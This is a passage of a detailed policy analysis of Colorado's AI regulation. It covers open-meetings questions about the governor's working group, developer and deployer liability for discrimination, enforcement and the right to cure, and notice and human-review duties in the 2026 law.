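No court appears to have ruled on a group convened by a governor. The closest precedent is the Colorado Court of Appeals' *Free Speech Defense Committee v. Thomas* (2003). David Thomas, an elected district attorney, had set up a citizens' advisory board of 20 to 25 people that met monthly. When he refused to let outsiders attend, they sued, arguing among other things that he was a "state agency" or "state authority" and that his board was therefore a state public body.

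The court disagreed, saying that those terms generally refer to state departments and to other bodies run by boards or commissions, whereas a district attorney is a single elected official. It also noted that the legislature had used the word "official" in the part of the definition about delegated decisions but not in the part about advisory bodies, and reasoned that legislators could have included officials' advisers if they had wanted to. The plaintiffs cited rulings from other states that had opened such boards, but the court discounted them because they did not involve elected officials.

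Much of this reasoning would protect Polis, because a governor is also a single elected official and the definition of an advisory body has not changed to cover him. Someone who wanted the meetings open would have to argue that the governor's office, rather than the governor, is a state agency and that the group belonged to it. The office did collect Rodriguez's priorities and describe the group's goals to the press, which gives that argument some support.

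A challenger could also point out that Thomas's board did much less than the working group. The board had no governing rules, its members did not vote or make written recommendations, and the trial judge found that its meetings served to "entertain and enlighten" them. The working group wrote a bill and voted on it, which makes it look far more like the kind of body the law was meant to open. But this difference does not address the court's main point, which concerned the official's status.

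#### Delegated decisions and the absence of legislators

It is also difficult to object that lawmaking was delegated to the group, because its draft bound nobody. Legislators could ignore or rewrite it, and they did tighten one of its main provisions, on the time companies have to fix violations. The bill they introduced was otherwise almost identical to the draft, so the group had great influence over the decision, but it didn't have the power to make it.

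*Open Meetings Law* (2018), a memo by the legislature's lawyers at the Office of Legislative Legal Services, describes a further test from a 2004 Colorado Supreme Court decision. The law covers a meeting only if the meeting has a meaningful connection to the policy-making powers of the public body that holds or attends it. One way to establish this connection is to show that the body later "rubber stamped" what was discussed at the meeting.

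The absence of legislators helped here. If several had attended, a challenger could have argued that the legislature was taking part in private talks and then approving the outcome. Even that argument would have faced an obstacle, because since March 2024 the law has defined the legislature's "public business" narrowly, as introduced bills and certain drafts and other matters before its committees. The framework was none of these while the group was writing it. A single legislator would also have fallen below the two-member threshold. Polis may therefore have been able to include one or two legislators, but excluding them all was safer.

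Arguing that the talks did not concern public business would have been a weak defence of the closed meetings. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Court of Appeals* describes a later case about county commissioners in Douglas County, in which judges overruled a lower court and found that 11 planned meetings held without public notice "clearly concerned public business or policymaking". Rewriting a state law is policymaking on any ordinary reading. A challenger would have more difficulty showing that the working group was a public body.

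#### The energy commission lawsuit

A pending case could clarify part of this. Roberts reports in *Lawsuit* that Brad Klafehn of the Colorado Native Plant Society asked in January 2026 to observe a working group of the Energy and Carbon Management Commission, which regulates oil and gas. The 15-member group was developing recommendations on protecting invertebrates and rare plants. The commission refused, and Klafehn sued in Denver District Court in May.

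The commission's chair, Jeff Robbins, argued that the law did not apply because only one commissioner took part and the group made no decisions. He denied wanting to avoid transparency and said the aim was to get work done and then bring it back to the full commission in public. Klafehn responds that the law expressly covers advisory bodies, whether or not they make decisions. His lawyer, Eric Maxfield, sits on the board of the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, the open-government group that Roberts directs, so the report comes from an organisation with a position on the matter.

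There appears to be no ruling yet in Klafehn's case. If he wins, the ruling will not automatically apply to groups like Polis's, because a commission with several members is much closer to the court's idea of a state agency than a governor is. Nobody appears to have brought a case against the AI group, and such a case would become even weaker if Klafehn loses because working groups that only advise are not public bodies.

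A successful challenge would also have had limited practical effect. Courts can invalidate the formal actions of a body that breaks the law, order it to comply and award the winner's legal costs. The working group's only formal action was to endorse a draft, and the legislature then passed its own bill after public hearings. The legislature's lawyers recommend opening a meeting when it is a "close call" whether the law applies. Polis had a reasonable argument that the law did not apply, but he could have followed that advice anyway, which would have made the talks somewhat less frank.

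The ten unpublished drafts may be easier to access than the meetings were. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition says in its *Guide to Colorado’s Open Records and Open Meetings Laws* that the governor's office is subject to the state's Open Records Act, which covers emails and documents that an office keeps for its public work. The office could try to withhold drafts by arguing that disclosure would stifle frank discussion within government, as the energy commission did with its working group's draft report. A requester could reply that most participants in this discussion did not work for the government. Drafts that only the members or Abramson kept may not be public records at all.

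## The dispute over who is liable for discrimination

The August 2025 deal collapsed mainly over who should be liable when an employer's use of another company's software leads to unlawful discrimination. The employer makes the decision, but the bias may come from the software.

### What each side wanted

Unions and consumer groups supported Rodriguez's special-session bill, SB 25B-004, which would often have let an injured person collect full damages from either the developer or the deployer of an AI system. This would have protected people if the company most to blame could not pay. Rodriguez gave a different reason at the bill's first hearing, according to The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*. He said deployers accused of discrimination might not know everything about the systems they had bought, and he worried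 that people would sue them for bias that came from the developer's product.

Developers did not want to be held responsible for their customers' conduct. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation testified that developers do not control how customers customise a system, while deployers do not build the underlying framework. Each group wanted to be responsible for the parts it controlled. The business coalition added that a company selling hiring software does not make the hiring decisions and cannot see enough of its customers' data to tell whether a decision was discriminatory. It also warned that deployers might leave it to their vendors to avoid discrimination.

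Rodriguez asked Adams Price, chairman of the Colorado Technology Association's board, whether a developer should be liable if a customer uses its system as intended, without modifying it, and the system causes harm. "Someone should have liability," Price replied. "I don't think both should have liability." He said the developer should not be jointly and severally liable in that case, but he did not say who should pay.

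Deployers did not want to be liable for tools they could not inspect. Rodriguez's bill offered them some relief by shifting, in KUNC's description, some of the regulatory burden from schools, local governments and other users to developers. But under shared liability, a deployer could also be held responsible for its vendor's mistakes. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer at the governor's Office of Information Technology, warned senators that the state could face "substantial legal liability" if vendors misused an AI system.

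### Two ways to divide the damages

Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect all the damages from any one wrongdoer. A company that pays more than its share can then try to recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution. Under proportional fault, also called several liability, each wrongdoer pays only in proportion to its blame.

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a developer's software to screen job applications, and the software rejects a qualified applicant because of her age. A court awards her $100,000 and finds the developer 20% at fault and the employer 80%. The employer is insolvent and can pay nothing.

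| | Joint and several liability | Proportional fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Employer pays | $0 | $0 |
| Applicant receives | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Who bears the missing $80,000 | The developer | The applicant |

Under joint and several liability, the developer has a right to recover $80,000 from the employer but cannot collect it because the employer has no money. The developer ends up paying five times its share so that the applicant is compensated in full.

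If both companies can pay, the applicant receives $100,000 under either rule, with the developer ultimately paying $20,000 and the employer $80,000. The rules therefore differ mainly in who bears the risk that one company cannot pay. That risk can also fall on the deployer. If the developer were insolvent, the employer would owe $100,000 under joint and several liability but only $80,000 under proportional fault. A school district that buys software from a small start-up would therefore have reason to worry about joint and several liability.

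### The clause that broke the August deal

The first version of SB 25B-004 would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system "facilitated", which could include violations other than discrimination. This rule would have overridden section 13-21-111.5 of Colorado's statutes, which generally limits each defendant's liability in injury cases to that defendant's share of the fault.

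A developer could escape joint liability only by proving that the violation resulted from the deployer's misuse of the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps, through contracts or otherwise, to prevent that misuse. It also had to prove either that it had not intended the misuse and could not reasonably have foreseen it, or that it had specifically disallowed the misuse in its disclosures to deployers.

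On Sunday 24 August Rodriguez replaced this clause on the Senate floor. The Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) contains his amendment, which made a developer jointly and severally liable with a deployer that had broken the law if all of these conditions were met:

- The deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
- The deployer used it in a manner that the developer intended or reasonably anticipated.
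- The output was not materially altered by data that the deployer had provided and that involved its own judgement or discretion.

A company that had to pay under this rule could seek contribution from the other company. The jury, or the judge if there was no jury, would set each company's percentage of fault.

The Sum & Substance listed the same conditions but joined them with "or", while the official text uses "and". With "or", the rule would have been much harsher, because any one of the conditions would have been enough.

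In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon blames the collapse of the deal on Rodriguez's removal of the original bill's protections for developers. This is only partly fair, because the amendment's conditions for liability would have excluded many cases of misuse, and developers would no longer have had to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. But prohibiting a practice would no longer have protected a developer that reasonably anticipated customers would ignore the prohibition while using the system for its advertised purpose. That developer could still have been liable for all the damages.

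Rodriguez withdrew the amendment that night so that he could keep negotiating.

### Who refused the compromise

Rodriguez and Titone blamed large technology companies, which were probably the most important opponents but not the only ones. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision "harmful", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025), so Rodriguez cannot have meant all of the state's main business groups when he said that business had accepted the compromise. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* describes a backlash from public bodies as well as industry.

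Titone told The Colorado Sun that the big companies "do not want any liability". The industry's position seems to have been less extreme, because it backed a rival bill, HB 25B-1008, that as introduced would have allowed claims against developers. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* (2025), designing, developing or using an AI system could create liability under the state's existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination acts if someone could establish a violation. A person could file a complaint against a developer with the Colorado Civil Rights Division.

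The rival bill had no joint and several liability clause, so it did not require a developer to pay a customer's share of the damages. It would have required vendors to indemnify public bodies, meaning cover their costs, for the vendors' own failure to comply. In contracts mainly for AI products or services, this indemnity would have applied even if the parties had left it out. Private employers would have had to negotiate their own terms.

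The industry could therefore accept some liability for developers' own violations. This may have been easy to concede, because a claimant might struggle to prove that a software company had broken laws that mostly concern employers, landlords and other businesses that deal directly with the public. The sponsors later cut these provisions when they reduced the bill to one that only delayed the law, so the legislature never had to choose between the two approaches.

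### The framework's answer

The AI Policy Working Group's draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), divided fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation of existing law". This division applied to claims under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and other state anti-discrimination laws when an automated decision-making technology (ADMT) had materially influenced a consequential decision.

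The framework created no new joint and several liability, but it preserved any that existing law permitted. Colorado's general fault statute permits such liability when defendants consciously conspire to commit a wrong, which would rarely describe an employer and its software vendor. The applicant in the invented example would therefore probably receive $20,000. The framework let both companies buy insurance against such claims but did not require it, so she might recover more if the insolvent employer had a policy.

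#### Protection for developers

A developer could be liable under this section only if two conditions were met:

- The deployer used the system in a manner that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for".
- The system materially influenced the decision, which means that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

Under the first condition, claimants could connect the developer to a use in several ways. A company that advertised its software for screening tenants probably could not avoid liability by prohibiting that use in its contracts, because advertising alone met the condition.

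However, the list left out uses that the developer merely anticipated, which Rodriguez's August amendment had included. Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants and learns that some employers use the scores to decide whom to lay off. If the company never intended, promoted, configured or agreed to this use, it would not be liable under the framework's rule, even though it knew about it. Under the first version of SB 25B-004, the company would have had to show that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the use.

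Deployers remained liable for their own acts and omissions. Under the framework, they were also liable for using a system in a way the developer had not intended, but only if the developer had supplied the required documentation of intended uses, known risks and limitations. This partly answered deployers' complaint that they could not inspect what they bought. But it is unclear who would be liable if the developer had not supplied the documentation, because the developer's protection against liability for unintended uses did not depend on supplying it.

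The framework also left open what a claimant must prove about a developer. It stated that a developer "may be held liable for a violation of existing law", but did not explain when building or selling software violates that law. The business coalition had argued in August that vendors do not make the decisions that anti-discrimination law governs. If courts agree, the deployer may be the only company at fault in many cases, which would make the rule for sharing damages less important than the attention it received in the negotiations implies.

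#### Contracts between developers and deployers

Under proportional fault, a vendor could still avoid paying its share of the damages by requiring its customers to cover it. The framework therefore voided any contract term that required one company to indemnify the other for damages resulting from the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. In the invented example, if the employer were solvent, the developer could not make it pay the developer's $20,000 as well as its own $80,000. The ban also protected vendors, so a large bank could not make a small software company pay for the bank's own discrimination.

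The one exception let a developer enforce an indemnity against a deployer if the developer had supplied the required documentation and the deployer had used the system in a way that the developer had not intended, documented, marketed, advertised or contracted for. The framework did not otherwise restrict commercial contracts. The Sum & Substance reported in March that the framework did not limit the enforceability of contract terms, but did not mention the ban on indemnities.

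The ban probably helps small deployers most. A school district, for example, has little power to renegotiate a large vendor's standard contract, and under the ban it would not need to.

The remaining clauses mostly protected claimants. A company could not use an ADMT's involvement in the decision, or its own compliance with the framework's other requirements, as a defense. The section also did not assign any share of the fault to the claimant unless existing law already allowed it.

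### What changed in the signed law

Legislators kept the framework's approach to liability in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed in May. The table compares the liability terms in the two documents.

| Issue | Framework | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | A developer or deployer, for a violation of existing law | A developer or deployer; this clause no longer mentions existing law, but the developer's protection still does |
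| How to divide damages | By relative fault | Same |
| Claimant's share of fault | None, unless existing law provides for it | Same, with a faulty cross-reference corrected |
| Joint and several liability | None beyond what existing law permits | Same |
| Developer's protection | No liability under this section for unintended uses | Same |
| Deployer's own acts | Deployer remains liable | Same |
| Indemnity for a company's own discrimination | Void "to that extent" | Void, without the words "to that extent" |
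| Exception to the indemnity ban | For uses the developer did not intend, document, market, advertise or contract for | Same, but the developer must not have configured the system for the use either |
| Liability under other state laws | Unaffected | Same |
| Using an ADMT, or complying with the act, as a defence | Not allowed | Same |
| Health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law | Exempt from the whole act, except for employment decisions | Exempt from most of the act, but not from its liability section |

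Deleting "to that extent" could affect contracts in which a single clause makes the customer cover all of a vendor's losses. Under the framework, only the part about the vendor's own discrimination would have been void. Under the 2026 law, a customer could argue that the entire clause is void. The law also preserves other contract terms between businesses, however, so a court might reject that argument.

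The change for health care is larger, at least in the text of the law. The 2026 law exempts hospitals and similar organisations from six sections, but not from the liability section, so the rules on shared fault and indemnities appear to apply to a hospital and its software vendor. The drafting is awkward, however, because one of the six sections contains the definitions that the liability rules depend on.

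### Who gave up what

Consumer and labour groups made the largest concession. They gave up the rule that would have let an injured person collect full damages from whichever company could pay, and they accepted that developers would not be liable under this section for misuse they had merely foreseen. In return, they got a clear statement that developers can be liable and a ban on contracts that would let either company avoid paying for its own discrimination.

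Developers gave up those contracts, which were a practical way to make customers pay for defects in the developers' products. They also had to accept that a developer and a deployer could both be liable for the same decision, which Price had opposed in August. Deployers accepted responsibility for using systems in unintended ways, but they no longer risked having to pay an insolvent vendor's share.

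On balance, the result was closer to what business groups had wanted. Furman told The Sum & Substance that she was particularly happy with how the framework assigned liability. After the special session, Simon had listed "liability safe harbors" among the things the industry had failed to get, and the 2026 law gave developers a safe harbor. Rodriguez, Titone and Representative Jennifer Bacon, the three original sponsors of SB 25B-004, all put their names to the new law.

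## The dispute over enforcement and the chance to fix violations

Loren Furman called enforcement the central sticking point the day before the working group first met. The Gazette did not report her reasons, but the terms of the 2024 law may explain them. The law imposed a long list of duties, with a possible fine for each violation, and gave companies no right to cure, meaning time to fix a violation before enforcement. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce complained about that omission in its *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024).

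Rodriguez's original bill contained a temporary right to cure. From July 2025 through June 2026, companies would have had 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general or a district attorney thought a cure was possible, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024). Legislators removed this right, along with the district attorneys' power to enforce the law, before they passed the bill.

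The final law instead offered a defence to companies that discovered and cured a violation themselves, as the statute's text on FindLaw shows. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, explains that a company could discover the violation through feedback it had encouraged from users or through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A company that first heard of a violation from the attorney general could not use the defence.

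"Enforcement" could also include compliance and reporting duties as well as penalties. The Gazette included critics' complaints about those duties in the 2024 law when it reported Adam Burrows's views on enforcement in March 2026. In this broader sense, the members had to settle what companies must do before a complaint and what could happen to them after one.

### The framework's enforcement terms

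Under the AI Policy Working Group's draft, only the attorney general could enforce the new duties. A violation would be an unfair or deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. The act's maximum civil penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026), the legislature's official estimate of the resulting bill's cost to the state.

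The framework created no new private right of action. The Consumer Protection Act generally allows private lawsuits, so the draft set aside any part of it that conflicted with the attorney general's exclusive authority. A job applicant who never received a required notice could complain to the attorney general but could not sue over the missing notice. If the employer had also discriminated against her, she could still sue under existing anti-discrimination law.

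Furman told The Sum & Substance that she was particularly happy about the bar on new private lawsuits. The bar preserved a protection that business groups already had. The 2024 law had not allowed such lawsuits either, as the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026), shows.

The framework introduced a right to cure violations. Suppose a lender uses a scoring system and fails to tell 500 applicants about it, and receives the attorney general's written notice on 1 March 2027. The lender would have had until 30 May to fix the problem and send a written statement describing the cure. If it did so, the attorney general could not seek penalties for that violation, but could still ask a court for an order to prevent future ones. Without a cure, penalties could reach $10 million if a court counted each missing notice separately.

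The attorney general did not have to offer a cure period for repeated violations, or when they could show that a company had knowingly broken the law. If a violation was discovered during an enforcement case, fixing it within 90 days of written notice would not rule out a penalty, but the court could take the fix into account.

The framework did not define what counted as a cure. The lender could put a notice on its website, which would inform later applicants but do little for the 500 it had already assessed. The framework did not define "repeated" either. A faulty automated process can make the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, and it was unclear whether a company in that position would lose its chance to cure.

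### The duties that disappeared

The framework dropped the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, along with requirements for impact assessments, risk-management programmes and reports to the attorney general about discrimination. Developers still had to document their systems, and deployers still had to notify people. Both had to keep records for at least three years to demonstrate compliance.

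Burrows called the end of the compliance and reporting requirements a huge win for businesses and consumers. He told Coltrain and Klamann that the 2024 law's reporting requirements and broad definitions were "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses". He argued that consumers also benefited because the framework kept the protections consumer groups thought were really needed and was "much more surgical" about them.

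Rodriguez disagreed about what was necessary. He had wanted developers to test their algorithms for discrimination and described the bill based on the framework as "more just like a notice bill", according to The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026). At the bill's first hearing, he said it had "no testing, no requirements", Woodruff reported.

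He still sponsored it, partly because he thought the risk of liability would encourage companies to look for bias before selling their products. That incentive is weaker than a duty to test, because it depends on people finding out that a system discriminated against them and proving it, and because a developer would usually pay only its own share of the damages.

Labour and research groups also regretted the loss of the assessments and annual reports. At the hearing, Robert Lindgren of the Colorado AFL-CIO said workers would have fewer protections without them, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute wanted developers and deployers to audit their systems and report the results every year.

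The lack of these reports affects enforcement as well as prevention, because the attorney general would depend more on complaints. People who do not know that software helped reject them have little reason to complain about it. The company's records could help an investigation once it began, but someone would first have to suspect a violation.

Parts of the framework also suited the attorney general's office. Weiser had worried about having to police every deployer, and the framework removed deployers' most demanding duties.

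It is unclear what consumer groups received in exchange for these duties. Business groups did better on enforcement, since they got fewer duties and a new chance to fix violations. Consumer groups gained mostly in other parts of the framework.

### Was the right to cure in the draft?

The AI Policy Working Group's final text includes the right to cure and sets out the 90-day period in a subsection headed "Notice and opportunity to cure". The Sum & Substance reported that the later bill included the right at the group's request. In May 2026 The Gazette reported that the right had been a sticking point for the group and that the group "did not include it in their draft", which is wrong if read literally.

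The Gazette may have meant the right to cure's expiry date, which it had just discussed and which was not in the draft. This fits Burrows's position, because he told the newspaper he was comfortable with the bill except for its language on the right to cure, and his complaint was about the expiry.

### From 90 days to 60, with an end date

Lawmakers made their main change to the framework before the bill's first hearing. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026), as introduced on 1 May, already had a 60-day cure period expiring on 1 January 2030, and the law Polis signed has the same terms.

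| | 2024 law | Framework | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the duties | Attorney general alone | Same | Same |
| New private right of action | No | No | No |
| Time to cure after a notice | None | 90 days | 60 days |
| When the attorney general must offer it | Never | Always, unless the violation was knowing or repeated | Only if they think a cure is possible, with the same exceptions |
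| Consequence of curing in time | Not applicable | No penalties, but court orders still possible | Not stated directly |
| Expiry of the right to cure | Not applicable | None | 1 January 2030 |
| Attorney general's reports on cures | None | None | Every January from 2028 |

The attorney general's new discretion may matter more than the lost 30 days. If an employer tells a rejected applicant about its software a year late, after filling the job, the attorney general could decide that the violation can't be fixed and go straight to court. Under the framework, the employer would have had 90 days to respond unless it had violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

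The new wording may be more lenient toward companies in one respect. The framework expressly allowed the attorney general to seek a court order after a company cured a violation. The signed law dropped that sentence and allows the attorney general to bring an action if the company fails to cure, which suggests that a company that does cure can avoid court. Armstrong and Vivek nevertheless wrote that court orders would remain available after a cure. Their description matches the framework better than the bill, so a court may have to decide whether such orders are still available.

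Rodriguez told The Gazette that the expiry date was the only change he had requested, so it is unclear who asked for the shorter period and the added discretion. Both resemble his original 2024 bill, which also had a temporary 60-day cure period that depended on whether officials thought a cure was possible.

He compared the framework's version to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". This was an exaggeration, because the framework did not guarantee a cure period for knowing or repeated violations and still allowed court orders. But if the attorney general could not prove that a company's first violation was knowing, the company could wait for a letter and then comply without paying anything.

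Rodriguez's better argument was that the bill required little. By 2030, he said, people building the technology "should be able to know" whether they were giving a disclosure. He was weighing enforcement against companies' other duties, much as Polis had asked the working group's members to do.

Burrows replied that companies founded later deserve the same chance to fix their mistakes. He told The Gazette that a start-up that opened two years later might misunderstand the law and not realise which disclosures it had to make. Lawyers and established companies should understand the law by 2030, as Rodriguez expected, but a new company's founders may be reading it for the first time. Giving each company a right to cure for its first three years in business would have addressed much of both men's concerns.

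Witnesses at the May hearing wanted opposite changes to the right to cure. The AFL-CIO and a local of the Communications Workers of America asked legislators to delete it. The local's president, Jade Kelly, said it took away one of the main protections against discrimination. However, the right does not prevent anyone from suing under anti-discrimination law, so it directly affects the attorney general's cases about notices, records and other duties under the new law.

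Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, asked Rodriguez to drop the expiry date. He called the notice-and-cure provision a "critical Band-Aid", especially for small developers whose products much larger companies use. Legislators accepted neither request.

They did require the attorney general to report how many cases they bring, how many cure periods they offer and how many companies fail to use them, with separate figures for developers and deployers. These figures could show whether companies are making honest mistakes or waiting for the attorney general to catch them. But the reporting duty expires with the right to cure, and only two reports are due before then, in January 2028 and January 2029, so legislators who want to extend the right will have about two years of evidence.

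### One office to enforce it

Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told the hearing that the attorney general's office lacked the resources to handle the number of violations he expected, and asked for a private right of action. The budget supports his concern. *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (McLeer, 2026) reported that new information from the Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, cut the required appropriation from $100,403 to $46,190. The smaller sum pays for 0.4 of a full-time lawyer for one year to consult interested groups and write the rules.

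There is no additional money for investigations. Armstrong and Vivek assumed that companies would obey the law, that few new cases would follow, and that the department would choose which complaints to investigate within its existing resources. They may be right about the number of cases, but few cases would not prove that companies were complying, because people cannot easily detect a missing notice.

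In October 2026 the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise did not bind future decisions. The objection is stronger because term limits require Attorney General Weiser to leave office days after the law takes effect. Crenshaw also wanted the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. These definitions would settle much of the uncertainty in the framework's wording, largely in companies' favour.

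A federal court order of 27 April 2026 could postpone enforcement further. Armstrong and Vivek describe it as barring the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law, or any legislation amending it, until the state finishes its rules and the court issues a decision in xAI's lawsuit. The right to cure expires on a fixed date, so if the order delays enforcement of the 2026 law, companies will have less than three years in which they might need that right.

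## The dispute over notice, explanation and human review

Most of the duties that the attorney general would enforce under the framework concern what a company must tell the people it makes decisions about and what it must do if they object. The working group kept the 2024 law's sequence of notice, explanation, correction and appeal, but required less of companies at most of these steps.

### Why companies feared appeals

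Colorado's 2024 law gave people a right to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A company could refuse to hear an appeal only if hearing it was not in the person's best interest, for instance because a delay might endanger their life.

The feasibility condition excluded very few appeals, since a person can technically review almost any decision about a job or a loan. The law did not limit the cost or number of appeals, and people could appeal without alleging discrimination or pointing to a mistake. The small-business exemption did not cover appeals, so a company with ten employees could skip the impact assessment but still had to hear every appeal.

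Some companies and educational institutions warned that appeals would take up most of their personnel, according to The Sum & Substance, which gave no figures. If an employer used software to reject 2,000 applicants for a job, one in ten appealed, and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. That would be a serious burden for a small business, but it would not come close to occupying most of a large employer's staff.

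In the spring of 2025, schools raised a broader complaint about cost. They feared expense and legal trouble "simply for using everyday software", the Denver Gazette's *Colorado Senate introduces bill aimed at fixing 2024 artificial intelligence* (2025) reported, and said they would have less money to hire and keep teachers. Schools and universities said they had been excluded from the talks on the law. Rodriguez replied that they had never brought their concerns to him.

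Rodriguez had already tried to narrow the right to appeal. In the June 2024 letter, he, Polis and Weiser proposed turning appeals into complaints to the attorney general. His 2025 bill, SB 25-318, would have tied appeals to existing employment law and sent them through the attorney general's office, according to the Denver Gazette. Either change would have spared companies from handling many direct appeals. But someone denied a loan because of a wrong income figure may have no discrimination complaint, and mainly needs the lender to look again.

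### What consumer groups wanted to keep

In a July 2025 summary of the 2024 law, Consumer Reports (2025) defended giving workers and consumers an explanation and a chance for human review after an adverse decision. It also wanted developers to give businesses the information they needed to provide both. AARP, which represents older Americans, worried about algorithms that automatically reject older job applicants.

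Rodriguez's own list of minimum requirements was shorter. In KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), he said he had given the governor's office two priorities, which he called his "core values": access to the decision and a chance to correct mistakes. "Access to the decision" could mean anything from learning that software was involved to seeing the reasons for a refusal. He did not mention human review, so the group could weaken that right and still meet his publicly stated minimum.

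### One applicant under both laws

Dana, an invented 58-year-old applicant, applies online for a bookkeeping job in Denver. The employer's software misreads the 22 years of experience on her résumé as 2 and scores her 41 out of 100. The employer interviews only people who score above 70, so it rejects her.

#### What the developer tells the employer

Under the AI Policy Working Group's framework, the developer must describe the software's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data. It must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, supply the information the employer needs for its notices to applicants, and announce updates likely to change the software's results. It can withhold trade secrets if it tells the employer it is doing so. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the software for such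 decisions.

The 2024 law also required developers to explain how they had tested for discrimination and what they had done to reduce it. It covered "reasonably foreseeable" limitations as well as known ones, so a developer that should have expected its software to misread dates on some résumés would have to warn the employer even if it had never checked. The framework requires a warning only if the developer knows about the problem, which gives developers less reason to look for faults.

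#### The first notice

Under the 2024 law, the employer must notify Dana before it makes the decision, directly if it can. It must explain in plain language what the system is, what it is for and what decision it will affect, and provide contact details.

The framework requires the employer to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it uses ADMT for consequential decisions and to say how to get more information. A prominent link beside the online application form is enough. Dana could easily apply without reading it, though many people would also ignore a longer notice.

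The 2024 notice also had to mention, where it applied, the right under the Colorado Privacy Act to opt out of automated profiling. The framework dropped this requirement from the first notice, so companies would not have to mention the right until it was too late to opt out of the decision. Rice (2026), in *SB 189*, a comparison of the two laws, points out that companies would have to tell people about their privacy rights only after an adverse decision, although the Privacy Act itself has no such limit.

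#### The explanation

Under the 2024 law, the employer must give Dana the "principal reason or reasons" for rejecting her. It must also tell her how and how much the system contributed to the decision, what type of data the system processed and where the data came from. If the employer writes that she has too little experience, Dana will probably realise that something has gone wrong. The law sets no deadline for the employer's statement.

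Under the framework, the employer has 30 days but must provide only a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The employer could accurately write that software scored the applications and that the applicants with the highest scores got interviews, but Dana still wouldn't know why her score was low.

If she asks for more, the employer has to tell her the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used, as far as the employer knows them. The description of the data might be "employment history, from your résumé". Rodriguez's August 2025 bill would have given her a list of the characteristics that most influenced the output, which would have been far more useful.

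Federal law already entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. *Colorado Special Session Update*, from Hudson Cook, a law firm that advises lenders, notes that the 2024 law's notices partly overlapped with such federal requirements. The framework let lenders send one combined notice. The loss of the "principal reasons" therefore matters more to job applicants, who often have no equivalent right, than to loan applicants.

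#### Correcting the mistake

Both laws let Dana correct wrong personal data, but she has to find the mistake first. The framework requires the employer to tell her how to request her data under state privacy law. If she requests it and sees "2 years", she can ask the employer to change it to 22.

She cannot demand a change to the score of 41, because the framework excludes opinions, predictions, scores and "protected evaluations". That exclusion is reasonable when a company disagrees with an applicant about her abilities, but here the score is wrong because the data are wrong. The framework does not require the employer to run the software again after a correction, so she also has to ask for a review.

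The Privacy Act normally excludes people acting as job applicants. The framework included applicants in its own definition of a consumer, but said that corrections should be "consistent with" the Privacy Act's section on consumer rights. The employer could argue that this section gives Dana no rights.

#### Asking for a person

Under the 2024 law, Dana's employer would have had to let a person review her appeal, because reading a résumé is feasible. But the law did not define human review, so a manager who glanced at the score and confirmed the rejection might have satisfied the requirement.

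The framework is much more specific about what counts as "meaningful human review". The reviewer has to:

- have the authority to change the decision
- be trained for the task
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- avoid defaulting to the software's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it

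A reviewer who met these conditions would read Dana's résumé and almost certainly notice her 22 years of experience. The reviewer would also have access to the principal factors behind her score, which the employer does not have to disclose to Dana.

But she can get this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the employer decides that a review is not commercially reasonable, she can only complain to the attorney general, and the employer may fill the job while she waits. The framework sets no deadline for completing a review. Rice says the 2024 law sets a 45-day limit for responding to requests, but the law's section on appeals has no such limit, and the figure probably comes from the Privacy Act.

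### What "commercially reasonable" might mean

The phrase addresses the complaint about swamped staff because a company can now cite the cost of a review as well as technical obstacles. Rice describes the change from "technically feasible" as narrowing the right. It does narrow when people can get a review, but the new definition also makes the review more demanding and therefore more expensive.

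The framework did not explain how to judge whether a review is commercially reasonable. A mortgage lender that refuses twenty people a month would struggle to argue that reviewing those decisions would cost too much. The employer with 2,000 rejected applicants has a better argument, though it could still review the applications of people who identify a specific error. If cost alone decided the matter, the companies that automate the most rejections would have the strongest case for refusing reviews, even though their decisions already get the least human attention.

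Companies thus gained a limit on the number of reviews, and consumer groups gained a standard for the quality of those reviews. It is unknown whether the members deliberately traded one for the other.

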